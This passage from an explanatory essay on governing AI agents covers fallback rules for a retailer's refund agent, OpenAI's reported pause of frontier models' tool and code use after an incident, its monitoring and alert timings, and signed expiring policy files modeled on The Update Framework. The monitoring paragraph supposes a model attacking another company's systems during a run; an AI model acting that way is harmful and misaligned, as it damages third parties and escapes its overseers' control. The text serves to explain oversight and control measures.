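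Stopping is never the best option in this example because going back to the old model prevents nearly all of the harm. That won't always work, since the supplier may have withdrawn the January model or the problem may have another cause. When the law on withdrawals changed in June, going back to January's configuration would have restored the incomplete answers. The fallback rule therefore has to suit the trigger. The retailer's clause relies on a partial stop, in which staff handle refunds and the agent only answers questions, because the shop can always do this, whatever its supplier offers.

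OpenAI used several of these options in August. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let each resume once it was secure enough. A full stop halts useful safety work, so OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the new environments.

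OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. But OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes, so a harmful run could continue for about an hour, which may be too long if a model is attacking another company's systems.

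The fallback rule also affects how quickly people finish the re-evaluation. Nobody at the shop is in a hurry if the agent carries on unchanged, but if the IT lead has stopped it from issuing refunds, the service manager will ask every morning when the re-evaluation will be done. That pressure is useful, though it can also discourage people from reporting a trigger. The person who watches for triggers should therefore not be the one who has to find extra staff when the agent stops.

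### Expiry dates that software enforces

An expiry date in a document has no effect unless somebody reads it. Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in software updates. An attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to hide new ones by repeatedly sending a computer the same old list of files. The list has a genuine signature, so the computer keeps running a program with a known flaw without warning its owner.

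The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting update systems, prevents this with expiry dates. The publisher signs small metadata files that describe the current version of the software, each with a version number and an expiry date. Before installing anything, the update program checks that the signature is genuine, the version number is no lower than the last one it accepted, and the expiry date hasn't passed. If any check fails, it refuses the files.

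Metadata files stay valid for different periods. A server may automatically renew one file every day to confirm that the list is current. The file that names the trusted keys may last a year, because people sign it by hand with keys they keep offline.

Expiry under this framework blocks new installations, but software already installed keeps running. A policy for an AI agent needs a stricter rule, with a program checking the policy's expiry date before each action.

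The retailer could put the essential parts of its policy in a signed file and have its payment system check the file before accepting each refund proposal. The managing director would sign the policy, which should expire at the end of January 2027, when the director's twenty working days run out, rather than on 1 January, when the re-evaluation begins. Every Monday, the IT lead would also sign a short confirmation that the test cases had shown nothing unusual. If each confirmation is valid for eight days and the IT lead misses a Monday, the payment system will stop accepting the agent's refund proposals on Tuesday, whereas under the ordinary clause a forgotten check has no effect.

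Software can check some parts of the policy by itself, including the model's name, the refund limit, the list of permissions, the number of proposals per clerk and whether anyone has edited the agent's instructions. It can count errors only after a person has judged which proposals were wrong. It can't determine whether a new law affects the policy, or whether an evening check is as good as approving each refund in advance. On those questions, it can only require a named person to sign an answer by a certain date. A frontier developer could apply the same idea by setting its computers to block any large training run that lacks a risk assessment signed in the past six months.

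Enforced expiry can fail too. If the director is ill at the end of January, the shop loses its agent for a reason unrelated to risk, so it needs a warning a few weeks ahead and a deputy who can sign. People also tend to automate tedious renewals. If the IT lead writes a script that signs the confirmation every Monday, the signature is no longer evidence that anyone looked at the results.

An expiry date also can't stop the people who hold the signing keys from signing a weaker policy. The Update Framework lets a publisher require several signatures on a file, so that one stolen key isn't enough to approve a malicious update. The retailer could likewise require signatures from both the director and the legal adviser, and keep every signed version. The director could then no longer change "any model change" to "major model changes" without the adviser's agreement, and an auditor could see who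 had agreed to the change and when.
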